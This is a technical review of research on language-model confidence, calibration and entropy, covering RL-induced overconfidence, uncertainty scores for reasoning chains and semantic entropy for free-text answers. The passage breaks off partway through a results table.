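Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, which was already post-trained, on mathematics problems. During training, the model's average confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. The table shows averages over five sets of competition and benchmark problems, with confidence calculated from token probabilities.

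| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Error where confidence exceeds accuracy | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The overall calibration error fell after GRPO, but overconfidence increased. Ma and colleagues point out that the overall error can fall simply because accuracy rises, so a lower value doesn't rule out that GRPO makes calibration worse. They therefore measure overconfidence separately, using only the error where confidence is higher than accuracy.

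Two details make the calibration figures hard to interpret. After training, the error in the third row is larger than the overall error, which its definition doesn't allow, so it must have been calculated differently. The paper also defines confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a 500-token solution, even an average probability of 0.98 per token would give a confidence of about 0.00004. The reported confidences are probably averages per token, and there is no reason to expect such an average to match the chance that the solution is right. The rise in confidence and the change in AUROC don't depend on that match.

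AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell on four of the five sets of mathematics problems. In a separate coding experiment, it rose on all three benchmarks after GRPO, in one case from 0.66 to 0.79. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model more confident without consistently lowering AUROC.

#### Two repairs

In Ma and colleagues' repair, the model writes a number for its confidence after each answer. A reward for answering correctly affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, while a separate reward for the number affects only the number's tokens. The number's reward is higher the closer the number is to a target, which is a weighted average of whether this answer was right (1 or 0) and the share of the group's answers that were right. For example, if two of eight answers are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.625 after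 a right answer and 0.125 after a wrong one.

The group's share matters because the penalty is the absolute difference between the number the model writes and the target, which is not a proper loss for a single right-or-wrong outcome. If a model is right 70% of the time and the target is always 0 or 1, it minimizes its expected penalty by writing 1 rather than 0.7. In practice, a version that used only individual outcomes was almost as well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.138 compared with 0.128 for the full method, but it was about two points less accurate.

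Before training, the confidence scores that Qwen3-8B wrote had a calibration error of 0.435. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 0.372, and the repair reduced it to 0.128. Accuracy with the repair was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO. RLCR, an earlier method that combines correctness and calibration in one reward, had a similar calibration error of 0.139 but a lower accuracy of 56.5%. The repaired scores also ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.91 on AIME 2024, although that set has only 30 problems.

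The repair improves only the written confidence number and does not restore the link between entropy and accuracy. The answer tokens still get the same reward as under GRPO, so their probabilities still tend towards overconfidence.

Ke and colleagues' method changes the token probabilities themselves. It gives more weight to low-probability right responses and high-probability wrong responses, compared with the rest of the group. They tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base with a variant of GRPO. Near the end of training, average entropy was 1.02 with the method and 0.50 without it. The gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses to the same problem was 1.06 standard deviations, up from 0.65. If the log-probabilities were normally distributed, these gaps would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.68.

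In Ke and colleagues' experiment, the higher-entropy model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. That model also solved 69.5% of problems in at least one of 32 attempts, compared with 67.1% for the lower-entropy model. Ke and colleagues tested only competition mathematics and models with up to 4 billion parameters, and did not try using the improved confidence to withhold or choose answers.

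### Ranking answers with miscalibrated probabilities

Overconfidence doesn't have to affect how a model ranks its answers. For example, if a calibrated model answers equal numbers of easy and hard yes-or-no questions and post-training then multiplies all its logits by four, the model becomes overconfident but ranks its answers in the same order.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
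| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence before | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Confidence after | 0.9998 | 0.84 |
| Entropy before (nats) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy after (nats) | 0.0015 | 0.45 |

The calibration error rises from zero to 0.17, but the AUROC stays at 0.70 because the model remains more confident on the easy questions than on the hard ones. But a fixed cut-off would stop working. Withholding every answer with an entropy above 0.5 nats would have caught all the hard questions before the change and would catch none of them afterwards.

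Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) found this pattern in real models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They gave 14 post-trained chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, in two wordings, about 600,000 prompts in total. They measured confidence as the probability of the letter the model chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The table shows accuracy and AUROC for six of them, averaged over the datasets.

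| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

More accurate models were generally better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.21 and not statistically significant. Plaut and colleagues conclude that, with current fine-tuning methods, stronger models should be better at ranking but not better calibrated. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in calibration. Accuracy alone also doesn't determine AUROC, since SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate but had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.76.

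AUROC also varied with the type of question. It averaged 0.72 across the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 0.58 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The models' accuracy on WinoGrande was no lower than usual, and GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.78 there. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky sentences mislead the models.

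Because the ranking survives, a cut-off can work if it is set using the post-trained model's answers. Plaut and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each model from just 20 questions with known answers, and withheld every answer with a lower probability. They awarded one point for a right answer and none for a withheld answer, and deducted two for a wrong one. Per 100 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0, Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When they deducted only one point for a wrong answer, the most accurate models gained much less, and GPT-4 Turbo improved by just 0.3. Very weak models gained the most, mainly because withholding every answer raises a negative score to zero.

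#### Entropy on right and wrong answers

Plaut and colleagues measured the probability of the top choice, not entropy. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports entropy for Qwen2.5-14B, apparently the base version, on MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into 14 languages. Entropy over the answer options averaged 0.41 on questions the model answered correctly and 0.98 on those it got wrong. The paper doesn't state the unit, but if it is nats, the maximum for four options is 1.39.

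The entropies varied a lot within each group, with apparent standard deviations of 0.41 for right answers and 0.33 for wrong ones. If both groups were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.86. This estimate is rough because entropy can't be negative and the right answers are probably bunched close to zero. Liu and colleagues take the difference between the averages as support for their assumption that confident wrong answers are less common than uncertain ones. The difference does support this, but we can't tell from it how many confident wrong answers there were.

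The difference is large enough to help in combining answers. Liu and colleagues considered a model that multiplies the probabilities it gives to the same options in different languages. If the model splits its probability evenly between two options in Swahili but gives one of them 90% in English, the product also gives that option 90%, because the even split has no effect. This method would answer 77.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.5% for the original model in English. It would not help when the model is confidently wrong in several languages.

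#### Frontier models

None of these studies tested a model at the frontier in late 2026. The strongest commercial model they tested is GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest open-weight models are from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The results of Plaut and colleagues suggest that models get better at ranking their answers as they get stronger, but it is unknown whether this holds for the models most people now use.

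Limited access to probabilities is part of the difficulty. In 2024, OpenAI's interface gave Plaut and colleagues token probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but not logits. The studies don't cover whether the leading companies provide probabilities for their current models. Nakkiran and colleagues' method needs only sampled answers, 50 per question, so outsiders could apply it to any model that lets them sample at a temperature of 1. So far, Nakkiran and colleagues have used it only on models whose weights they could download.

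## Entropy along a chain of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers can measure two kinds of entropy. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over all or part of the response. Answer entropy is the uncertainty about the final answer at a given point in the reasoning. To estimate it, researchers sample several continuations from that point and calculate the entropy of their final answers. If 12 of 16 continuations end in one answer and 4 in another, the estimate is 0.56 nats.

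Both kinds of entropy tend to be lower when the model is right. Much of this comes from differences between easy and hard questions, so entropy is less useful for choosing among several answers to the same question.

### Answer entropy and the right answer

The earlier proof showed that a fall in answer entropy does not guarantee that the right answer has become more likely. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured how closely the two are related in sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 34 billion parameters. They used two sets of school-level word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and algebra problems from a competition mathematics set (MATH).

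Each model wrote one chain of reasoning per question, up to 600 tokens. At regular intervals along the chain, the researchers sampled 16 continuations and recorded the answer entropy and the surprisal of the right answer. They calculated the correlation between the two along each chain, then averaged it over the questions. A coefficient near 1 means the right answer becomes more likely as entropy falls, while a negative coefficient means it becomes less likely.

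| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, base | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The coefficient was higher after instruction tuning in 23 of 24 comparisons across these six pairs and four benchmarks. However, the Qwen base models already had strongly positive coefficients on GSM8K, so entropy can fall towards the right answer without post-training.

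A fine-tuning experiment supports the idea that worked solutions strengthen the link. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues trained the Gemma 2 2B base model on GSM8K solutions for three passes and measured the coefficient every 25 steps. It started negative, rose steadily and stayed positive. The loss was ordinary cross-entropy, so the change came from the content of the training text rather than a different objective.

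The link also depends on the content of the reasoning, not just its length. Shuffling the tokens of each partial chain before sampling the continuations lowered the coefficient for the Qwen2.5 3B base model from 0.68 to −0.13.

#### What the coefficient measures

The coefficient depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the probability of the one the model favours rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.98. Answer entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.10 nats. The coefficient is 0.91 if the favoured answer is right, because the surprisal of the right answer also falls, and −1.00 if the favoured answer is wrong, because that surprisal rises. A model whose reasoning always followed this path would have an average coefficient of 0.53 if it was right on 80% of questions, and −0.24 if it was right on 40%.

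Accuracy could therefore explain much of the table. The Qwen base models may have high coefficients on GSM8K because they can already solve most of its problems, and coefficients are lower on MATH because its problems are harder. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues explain the MATH results similarly, saying that the link weakens when a task exceeds a model's abilities. Comparing models of equal accuracy would show whether post-training has any further effect.

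The most extreme exception is a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained on the larger reasoning model's output. Its coefficient was 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH. The 600-token limit may be responsible, because reasoning models often write much more than that before they answer. The researchers counted every response without a readable answer as the same "null" answer, so if most continuations ran out of tokens, answer entropy would fall towards zero while the right answer became rarer.

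A later experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026), which also limited chains to 600 tokens, makes this more plausible. The distilled model solved only 34% of GSM8K problems and 23% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant of similar size, solved 85% and 51%.

Estimating surprisal from 16 samples also causes a problem when none of them gives the right answer. The right answer's estimated probability is then zero and its estimated surprisal is infinite, so the coefficient depends on what value the calculation substitutes for the zero.

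### Why calibration can get worse while the coefficient rises

The higher coefficients here are consistent with the previous section's finding that post-training makes models overconfident. Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy across many questions, while the coefficient compares changes in two quantities within one chain. The table shows an invented model before and after post-training, again with two possible answers per question.

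| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favoured answer along the chain | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.18 |
| Average coefficient | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| AUROC of final answer entropy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Post-training raises the coefficient because more chains move towards the right answer. But it worsens calibration, because confidence rises by 38 percentage points while accuracy rises by only 20. Both can happen because the coefficient does not measure whether a confidence of 0.98 is too high.

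The last row shows that a high coefficient doesn't make entropy useful for finding errors. Every chain in the example ends with the same entropy, whether its answer is right or wrong. Researchers need the right answer to calculate the coefficient, but someone using the model sees only the entropy.

The two findings also come partly from different tasks. Most of the evidence for overconfidence comes from direct answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on GSM8K. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would measure both calibration and the coefficient on the same chains, before and after post-training.

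Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, measured calibration and answer entropy in one post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The calibration error of the model's token-based confidence rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth, even though the path of its answer entropy helped predict which answers were right. This only weakly supports the explanation above. Zhao converted token probabilities into confidence with an arbitrary formula that gave every problem a value between 0.802 and 0.818 at the first step, when overall accuracy was 63%. The calibration error may also have risen just because problems that need eight steps are harder.

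### Whether entropy falls at every step

Zhao sampled five continuations after each step and called a chain monotone if its answer entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. On the full GSM8K test set, monotone chains were right 93.2% of the time and other chains 81.7%. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

In a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems, the total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict accuracy (correlation −0.06). One reason may be that the total depends on where a chain starts. If all five continuations agree at every step, entropy stays at zero, so the total fall is zero even though the question is probably easy. If the five continuations all disagree at the first step and split three to two at the last, entropy falls by 0.94 nats, but the model is still unsure.

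Cochran preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan, then repeated the study with four models. With Zhao's main model, monotone chains were more accurate by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500. The finding that the total fall in entropy is uninformative was less robust. It held on GSM8K, where the correlation was −0.02, but the correlation on MATH-500 was 0.41.

Entropy at the final step, a simpler measure, did better than either. Its AUROC was higher than the monotone label's in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. This comparison may favour final entropy, because Cochran judged correctness by the majority answer among the same five samples used to calculate that entropy. The label was nearly useless for the distilled DeepSeek model, since only about one chain in a hundred was monotone, but the number of steps at which entropy rose still helped to predict that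 model's errors.

### Finding easy questions and choosing right answers

Zhao and Cochran analysed one chain per question, so their results don't show whether entropy can identify the best of several answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested the two abilities separately. They give an example with two questions and ten responses to each:

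| | Right responses | Wrong responses | Certainty score of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Pooling the twenty responses gives 100 pairs of one right and one wrong response. The right response has the higher score in 81 pairs and the lower score in one. In the other 18, both responses come from the same question and tie, so each pair counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5 because all ten responses have the same score, as in the thought experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

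Zhou and colleagues sampled 512 responses per question from five reasoning models. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They calculated four scores from the 20 most probable tokens at each position and averaged each score over the response:

- **Negative entropy**, which is higher when the model is more certain.
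- **Maximum log-probability**, the logarithm of the top token's probability.
- **Self-certainty**, the average surprisal of the 20 tokens. It is high when the alternatives to the top token are very unlikely.
- **Logit gap**, the difference between the logits of the first and twentieth tokens.

The within-question measure is the AUROC of certainty for separating right from wrong responses, calculated for each question that had both and then averaged over questions. The between-question measure uses pairs of questions on which the model had different accuracies, and is the fraction of pairs in which the question with higher accuracy also had higher average certainty. Chance is 0.5 for both.

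| Model | Entropy, same question | Entropy, between questions | Logit gap, same question | Logit gap, between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.499 | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.502 | 0.643 | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.666 | 0.774 | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.482 | 0.623 | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.510 | 0.632 | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.740 |

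Every score was better at ranking questions than at ranking answers to the same question. For four of the five models, average entropy barely helped choose among answers. Maximum log-probability gave almost the same results as entropy, and self-certainty gave almost the same results as the logit gap.

One possible reason for the logit gap's advantage is that entropy hardly changes once the top token has nearly all the probability. With two possible tokens, raising the top probability from 0.999 to 0.999999 doubles the logit gap from 6.9 to 13.8 but lowers entropy by less than 0.01 nats. Average entropy therefore depends mostly on a minority of uncertain tokens, and many of these may concern wording rather than the answer.

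#### How much of the difference comes from difficulty

Pooled results can almost completely hide how poorly entropy separates right from wrong responses to the same question. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, entropy had a pooled AUROC of 0.71, but 99% of the pairs of right and wrong responses came from different questions. For pairs from the same question, entropy ranked the two responses correctly only 51% of the time, where chance is 50%.

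This should make readers cautious about pooled figures from other studies. *REWIND* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.746 for average token entropy on MATH-500, with 20 responses per question. If that figure pools all the questions, it could come mostly from differences in difficulty between them. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) found the same problem in predictors of whether a chain will end in the right answer, where much of what they captured across questions was difficulty or solvability rather than progress within the chain.

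Part of the gap that Zhou and colleagues found comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. These questions count only in the between-question comparison, because the same-question comparison needs both right and wrong answers. Removing them lowered the average between-question result for entropy from 0.664 to 0.608, still clearly above the same-question result of 0.532. For the logit gap, the between-question result fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its remaining difference from the same-question result of 0.615 could be due to chance.

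Certainty can help a model choose its next reasoning step. In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) had Qwen and Llama models with up to 3 billion parameters write two, four or eight versions of each step and keep the one with the highest self-certainty. On MATH-500, this matched or beat both a single response and a majority vote with a similar number of tokens. Choosing only the first three steps this way, from 16 versions each, gave most of the improvement.

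Legrand and colleagues also found that correct chains had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. They compared chains from different questions, however, so differences in question difficulty could explain the result. When Zhou and colleagues compared chains for the same question, the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level.

### Estimating accuracy on a whole set of questions

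A score that can't reliably identify individual errors may still be useful for estimating a model's overall accuracy. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested this with nine models of 3 billion to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. They computed ten statistics of the token entropies in each response, including the mean, the maximum and several percentiles, and trained a classifier to predict from these whether the response was right. They then averaged the classifier's predictions over a benchmark to estimate the model's accuracy.

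The researchers trained each model's classifier on the easy GSM8K and the hard OlympiadBench, then tested it on the other eight benchmarks. The average error was 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini, between 7 and 13 for seven other models, and 15 for GPT-OSS-20B. When they trained on two benchmarks of medium difficulty instead, the errors were larger, from 9 to 19 points. The classifier probably needs examples of both easy successes and hard failures.

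These errors were only weakly related to how well the classifier ranked individual responses. Per-response AUROC explained 0.5% of the variation in error with the first pair of training benchmarks and 10% with the second. The method only requires the classifier's predictions to be right on average, like those of System A in the first section, so errors on individual responses can cancel out.

The classifier was no better than a single cut-off on one statistic. Across all choices of training benchmarks, the median error was 13 points with the classifier and 8 with a cut-off on maximum entropy. Unlike the cut-off, the classifier can also predict scores that aren't simply right or wrong.

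Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used this to estimate the quality of responses to real chatbot requests, as rated by another language model. They divided the requests into 11 categories and predicted the average rating of each from the other ten. For four of the nine models, the predictions correlated with the ratings at between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, including GPT-OSS-20B and both Qwen3 models, the correlations were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the reason is unknown. A company would therefore have to check the method on its own model before relying on it.

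#### Average and total entropy

How researchers combine token entropies can matter more than the choice of model. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.56, while total entropy, the sum over all tokens, had an AUROC of 0.89. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average had 0.77 and the total had 0.91.

Total entropy also increases with the length of the response, and Legrand and colleagues found that long chains were more often wrong, so some of total entropy's advantage may come from length. The limit of 2,048 tokens per response may have strengthened the link between length and error, since a reasoning model that hits the limit before answering produces a long response that counts as wrong. On the chatbot requests, where length was a poor predictor for most models, total entropy did badly. For Phi-3.5-mini, its correlation with the ratings was 0.14, compared with 0.91 for average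 entropy.

### Token types and positions

Average entropy also depends on the kinds of tokens in a response. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by their characters and found large differences in entropy, averaged here over the five models.

| Token type | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Words | 0.535 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 0.238 |
| Mathematical symbols | 0.163 |
| Digits | 0.047 |

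With these averages, a response that is half words and half digits would have an average entropy of 0.29 nats, and one that is 90% words and 10% digits would have 0.49 nats. This difference comes only from the mix of words and digits, so it can't be used to tell which response is right.

Position within a word has a similar effect. In two-token words, the first token had an average entropy of 0.447 nats and the second 0.050, because the first token usually determines the rest of the word.

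Ignoring the later tokens of each word raised entropy's same-question AUROC by only 0.001, and ignoring digits (and a few unclassified tokens) raised it by only 0.008. Differences between token types therefore don't fully explain why entropy is such a poor way to choose among answers.

Measuring entropy over only part of the response helped more. Entropy over the last 1,000 tokens had a same-question AUROC of 0.589, up from 0.532 for the whole response. For ranking questions by difficulty, the first 1,000 tokens did better than the whole response, at 0.708 compared with 0.664. Information about difficulty is therefore available early, while information about a particular answer appears mostly near the end. Removing the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens still left the logit gap with an AUROC of 0.63, so the answer's position at the end doesn't fully explain this pattern.

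### Using certainty to save computation

Zhou and colleagues used these findings to decide how many responses to sample and how to combine them. Their baseline takes a majority vote over 256 responses to each question. Their method works in two stages:

1. It samples responses until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a cut-off over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it reaches 256. Questions that look hard therefore get more samples.
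2. It ranks the responses by their logit gap over the last 500 tokens and gives higher-ranked responses more weight in the vote.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 256 responses | 78.71% | 100% |
| Early stopping of sampling, majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early stopping of sampling, weighted vote | 79.54% | 17.6% |

All of the saving comes from the first stage, while the second adds 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the saving would probably be possible without a certainty score, because votes beyond the first few dozen rarely change the result. Weighting improved accuracy by 2.6 points for Gemma 4 E4B, but Gemma 4 26B did slightly worse with it than with a plain majority vote.

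#### Ending the reasoning early

Another way to save tokens is to end a single chain of reasoning early when token entropy is low. In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave models up to four rounds of reasoning per question, with up to 8,192 tokens per round. If average token entropy in the first round was below the typical value for correct answers, reasoning stopped there. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on the two AIME sets and GPQA-Diamond.

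They report savings of 27% to 51% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. After all four rounds, the models were right on 88% to 100% of the questions that met the stopping rule. These results look promising, but three details make them less certain:

- The savings on AIME, which has 30 problems per set, are all exact multiples of one thirtieth. They therefore appear to be the share of questions that stopped early and not the share of tokens saved. A question that stops after one of four equally long rounds saves three quarters of its tokens, so the true savings may be closer to 20% to 38%.
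- The 100% accuracies on AIME come from only 11 to 13 questions each. Because they use the answers after all four rounds, they don't directly show that the first-round answers were right.
- The paper contains conflicting figures. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, one table gives no change in accuracy and another gives a loss of two points.

The cut-off also has to be set separately for each model and set of questions. Qwen3-30B's wrong answers on AIME 2024 had an average entropy of 0.31 nats, while GPT-OSS-20B's right answers on GPQA-Diamond averaged 0.60. A cut-off that worked for Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024 would almost never let GPT-OSS-20B stop on GPQA-Diamond. Sharma and Chopra suggest that five to ten questions with known answers are enough to set the cut-off.

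The researchers found no useful difference in average entropy between Llama 3.3 70B's right and wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond (0.17 and 0.18 nats). They conclude that entropy becomes informative only with the more advanced post-training of reasoning models. One model on one benchmark is too little evidence for this, and averaging may partly explain the result. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, average entropy was also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, while total entropy worked well.

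*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that entropy can dip briefly while the model is still uncertain, so a method that checks it repeatedly against a simple cut-off can end the reasoning too soon. The paper's method instead averages entropy over several intermediate answers and stops only when there is enough evidence of a lasting change. This makes early stopping less frequent, but entropy can also fall and stay low when the model has settled on a wrong answer.

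## Free-text answers, ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers

Predictive entropy can serve as a proxy for the chance of error only when each output is a different answer and exactly one of them is right. Free text often does not meet this condition. The same answer can be worded in many ways, and a question such as "Name a desert animal" has many right answers, so entropy can be high even when the answers are correct. An ambiguous question can instead lead to a low-entropy answer based on a reading the user did not intend.

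### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", to measure a model's confidence. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of grouping to measure its uncertainty. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it widely. It takes four steps:

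1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other. A language model, or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the samples.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

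The table shows two invented sets of ten answers. The second question, about a cancer drug, comes from Farquhar and colleagues. The right answer is KRAS G12C.

| Question | Sampled answers | Entropy of wordings (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (2), "Lyon" (1) | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| What is the target of sotorasib? | "KRAS G12C" (5), "KRAS G12D" (5) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

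The model's answers about France have a higher entropy over wordings than its answers about the drug, although nine of the ten answers about France are right. Their semantic entropy is lower. With ten samples, semantic entropy can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so *HalluScan* (2026) divides it by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Whether the missing day and month matter depends on what the user wants to know.

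Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on five question sets, with answers about a sentence long. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

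Semantic entropy is designed to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the samples then all fall into one group and the entropy is zero.

### Newer benchmarks of free-text answers

Semantic entropy still does well on factual questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, its average AUROC was 0.826 on TriviaQA, 0.760 on BioASQ and 0.702 on MedicalQA. The probability of the whole answer, without grouping answers by meaning, scored 0.646, 0.662 and 0.622.

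Results are much worse on other tasks. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 uncertainty scores on trivia, school mathematics and programming, with models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table gives the AUROC of two of these scores for four small models.

| Model | TriviaQA, average token entropy | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | GSM8K, average token entropy | GSM8K, semantic entropy |
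|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0.376 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.825 | 0.753 | 0.433 | 0.511 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.581 | 0.769 | 0.533 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.590 | 0.814 | 0.506 | 0.604 |

On TriviaQA, grouping answers by meaning helped the Llama models a lot, made no difference for the smaller Qwen model, and did worse than token entropy for the larger one. Counting the groups instead of calculating their entropy did slightly better than semantic entropy for all four models.

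On GSM8K, both scores were mostly close to chance. The models solved only a few percent of these problems without reasoning, so each AUROC is computed from few right answers and has a standard error of up to about five points. The result is weak evidence about models that reason before answering, for which entropy was informative on the same problems.

Both scores were also close to chance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53 for the two Qwen models and Llama 3.2 1B. One likely reason is that the model that groups the answers learned entailment from ordinary sentences and may be unable to tell whether two differently written programs do the same thing. Asking Qwen3-1.7B whether its program was correct worked better, with an AUROC of 0.70, but the same method gave 0.36 with Llama 3.2 1B.

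Semantic entropy also did badly in *BEACON* (2026), with an AUROC of 0.595 on that paper's own benchmark. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other features reached 0.825.

Repeated errors probably explain some of the weak results. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that when a model hallucinated, its sampled answers often all fell into one group, which makes semantic entropy zero. The share of hallucinations where this happened ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of often ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Token probabilities still helped, because a typical hallucinated answer had higher token uncertainty than a typical sound one on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations had lower token uncertainty than the median sound answer, so combining the two scores would still miss many of them.

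### Several right answers

Grouping answers by meaning doesn't keep entropy low when a question has many correct answers with different meanings. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and gives 20 correct answers equal probability, its semantic entropy is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, even though it is never wrong. If a question has only one right answer and the model splits its probability evenly between that answer and a wrong one, its entropy is only 0.69 nats, but it is wrong half the time.

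Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters by writing each question in three versions. They started with questions that have a list of right answers, such as the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War. GPT-5 drafted the new versions, and human annotators checked and corrected them, which left 539 questions of each type:

- **One right answer.** The question contains enough detail to rule out all but one item on the list.
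- **Several right answers.** The question asks for any one item, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- **Ambiguous.** The single-answer question loses a key detail, so that nobody could answer it without asking what it refers to.

The study tested 16 scores on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. It compared them by prediction–rejection ratio, which is the gain in accuracy from withholding the most uncertain answers first, up to 75% of the total, divided by the gain from a perfect ranking. A ratio of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages over the five models.

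| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
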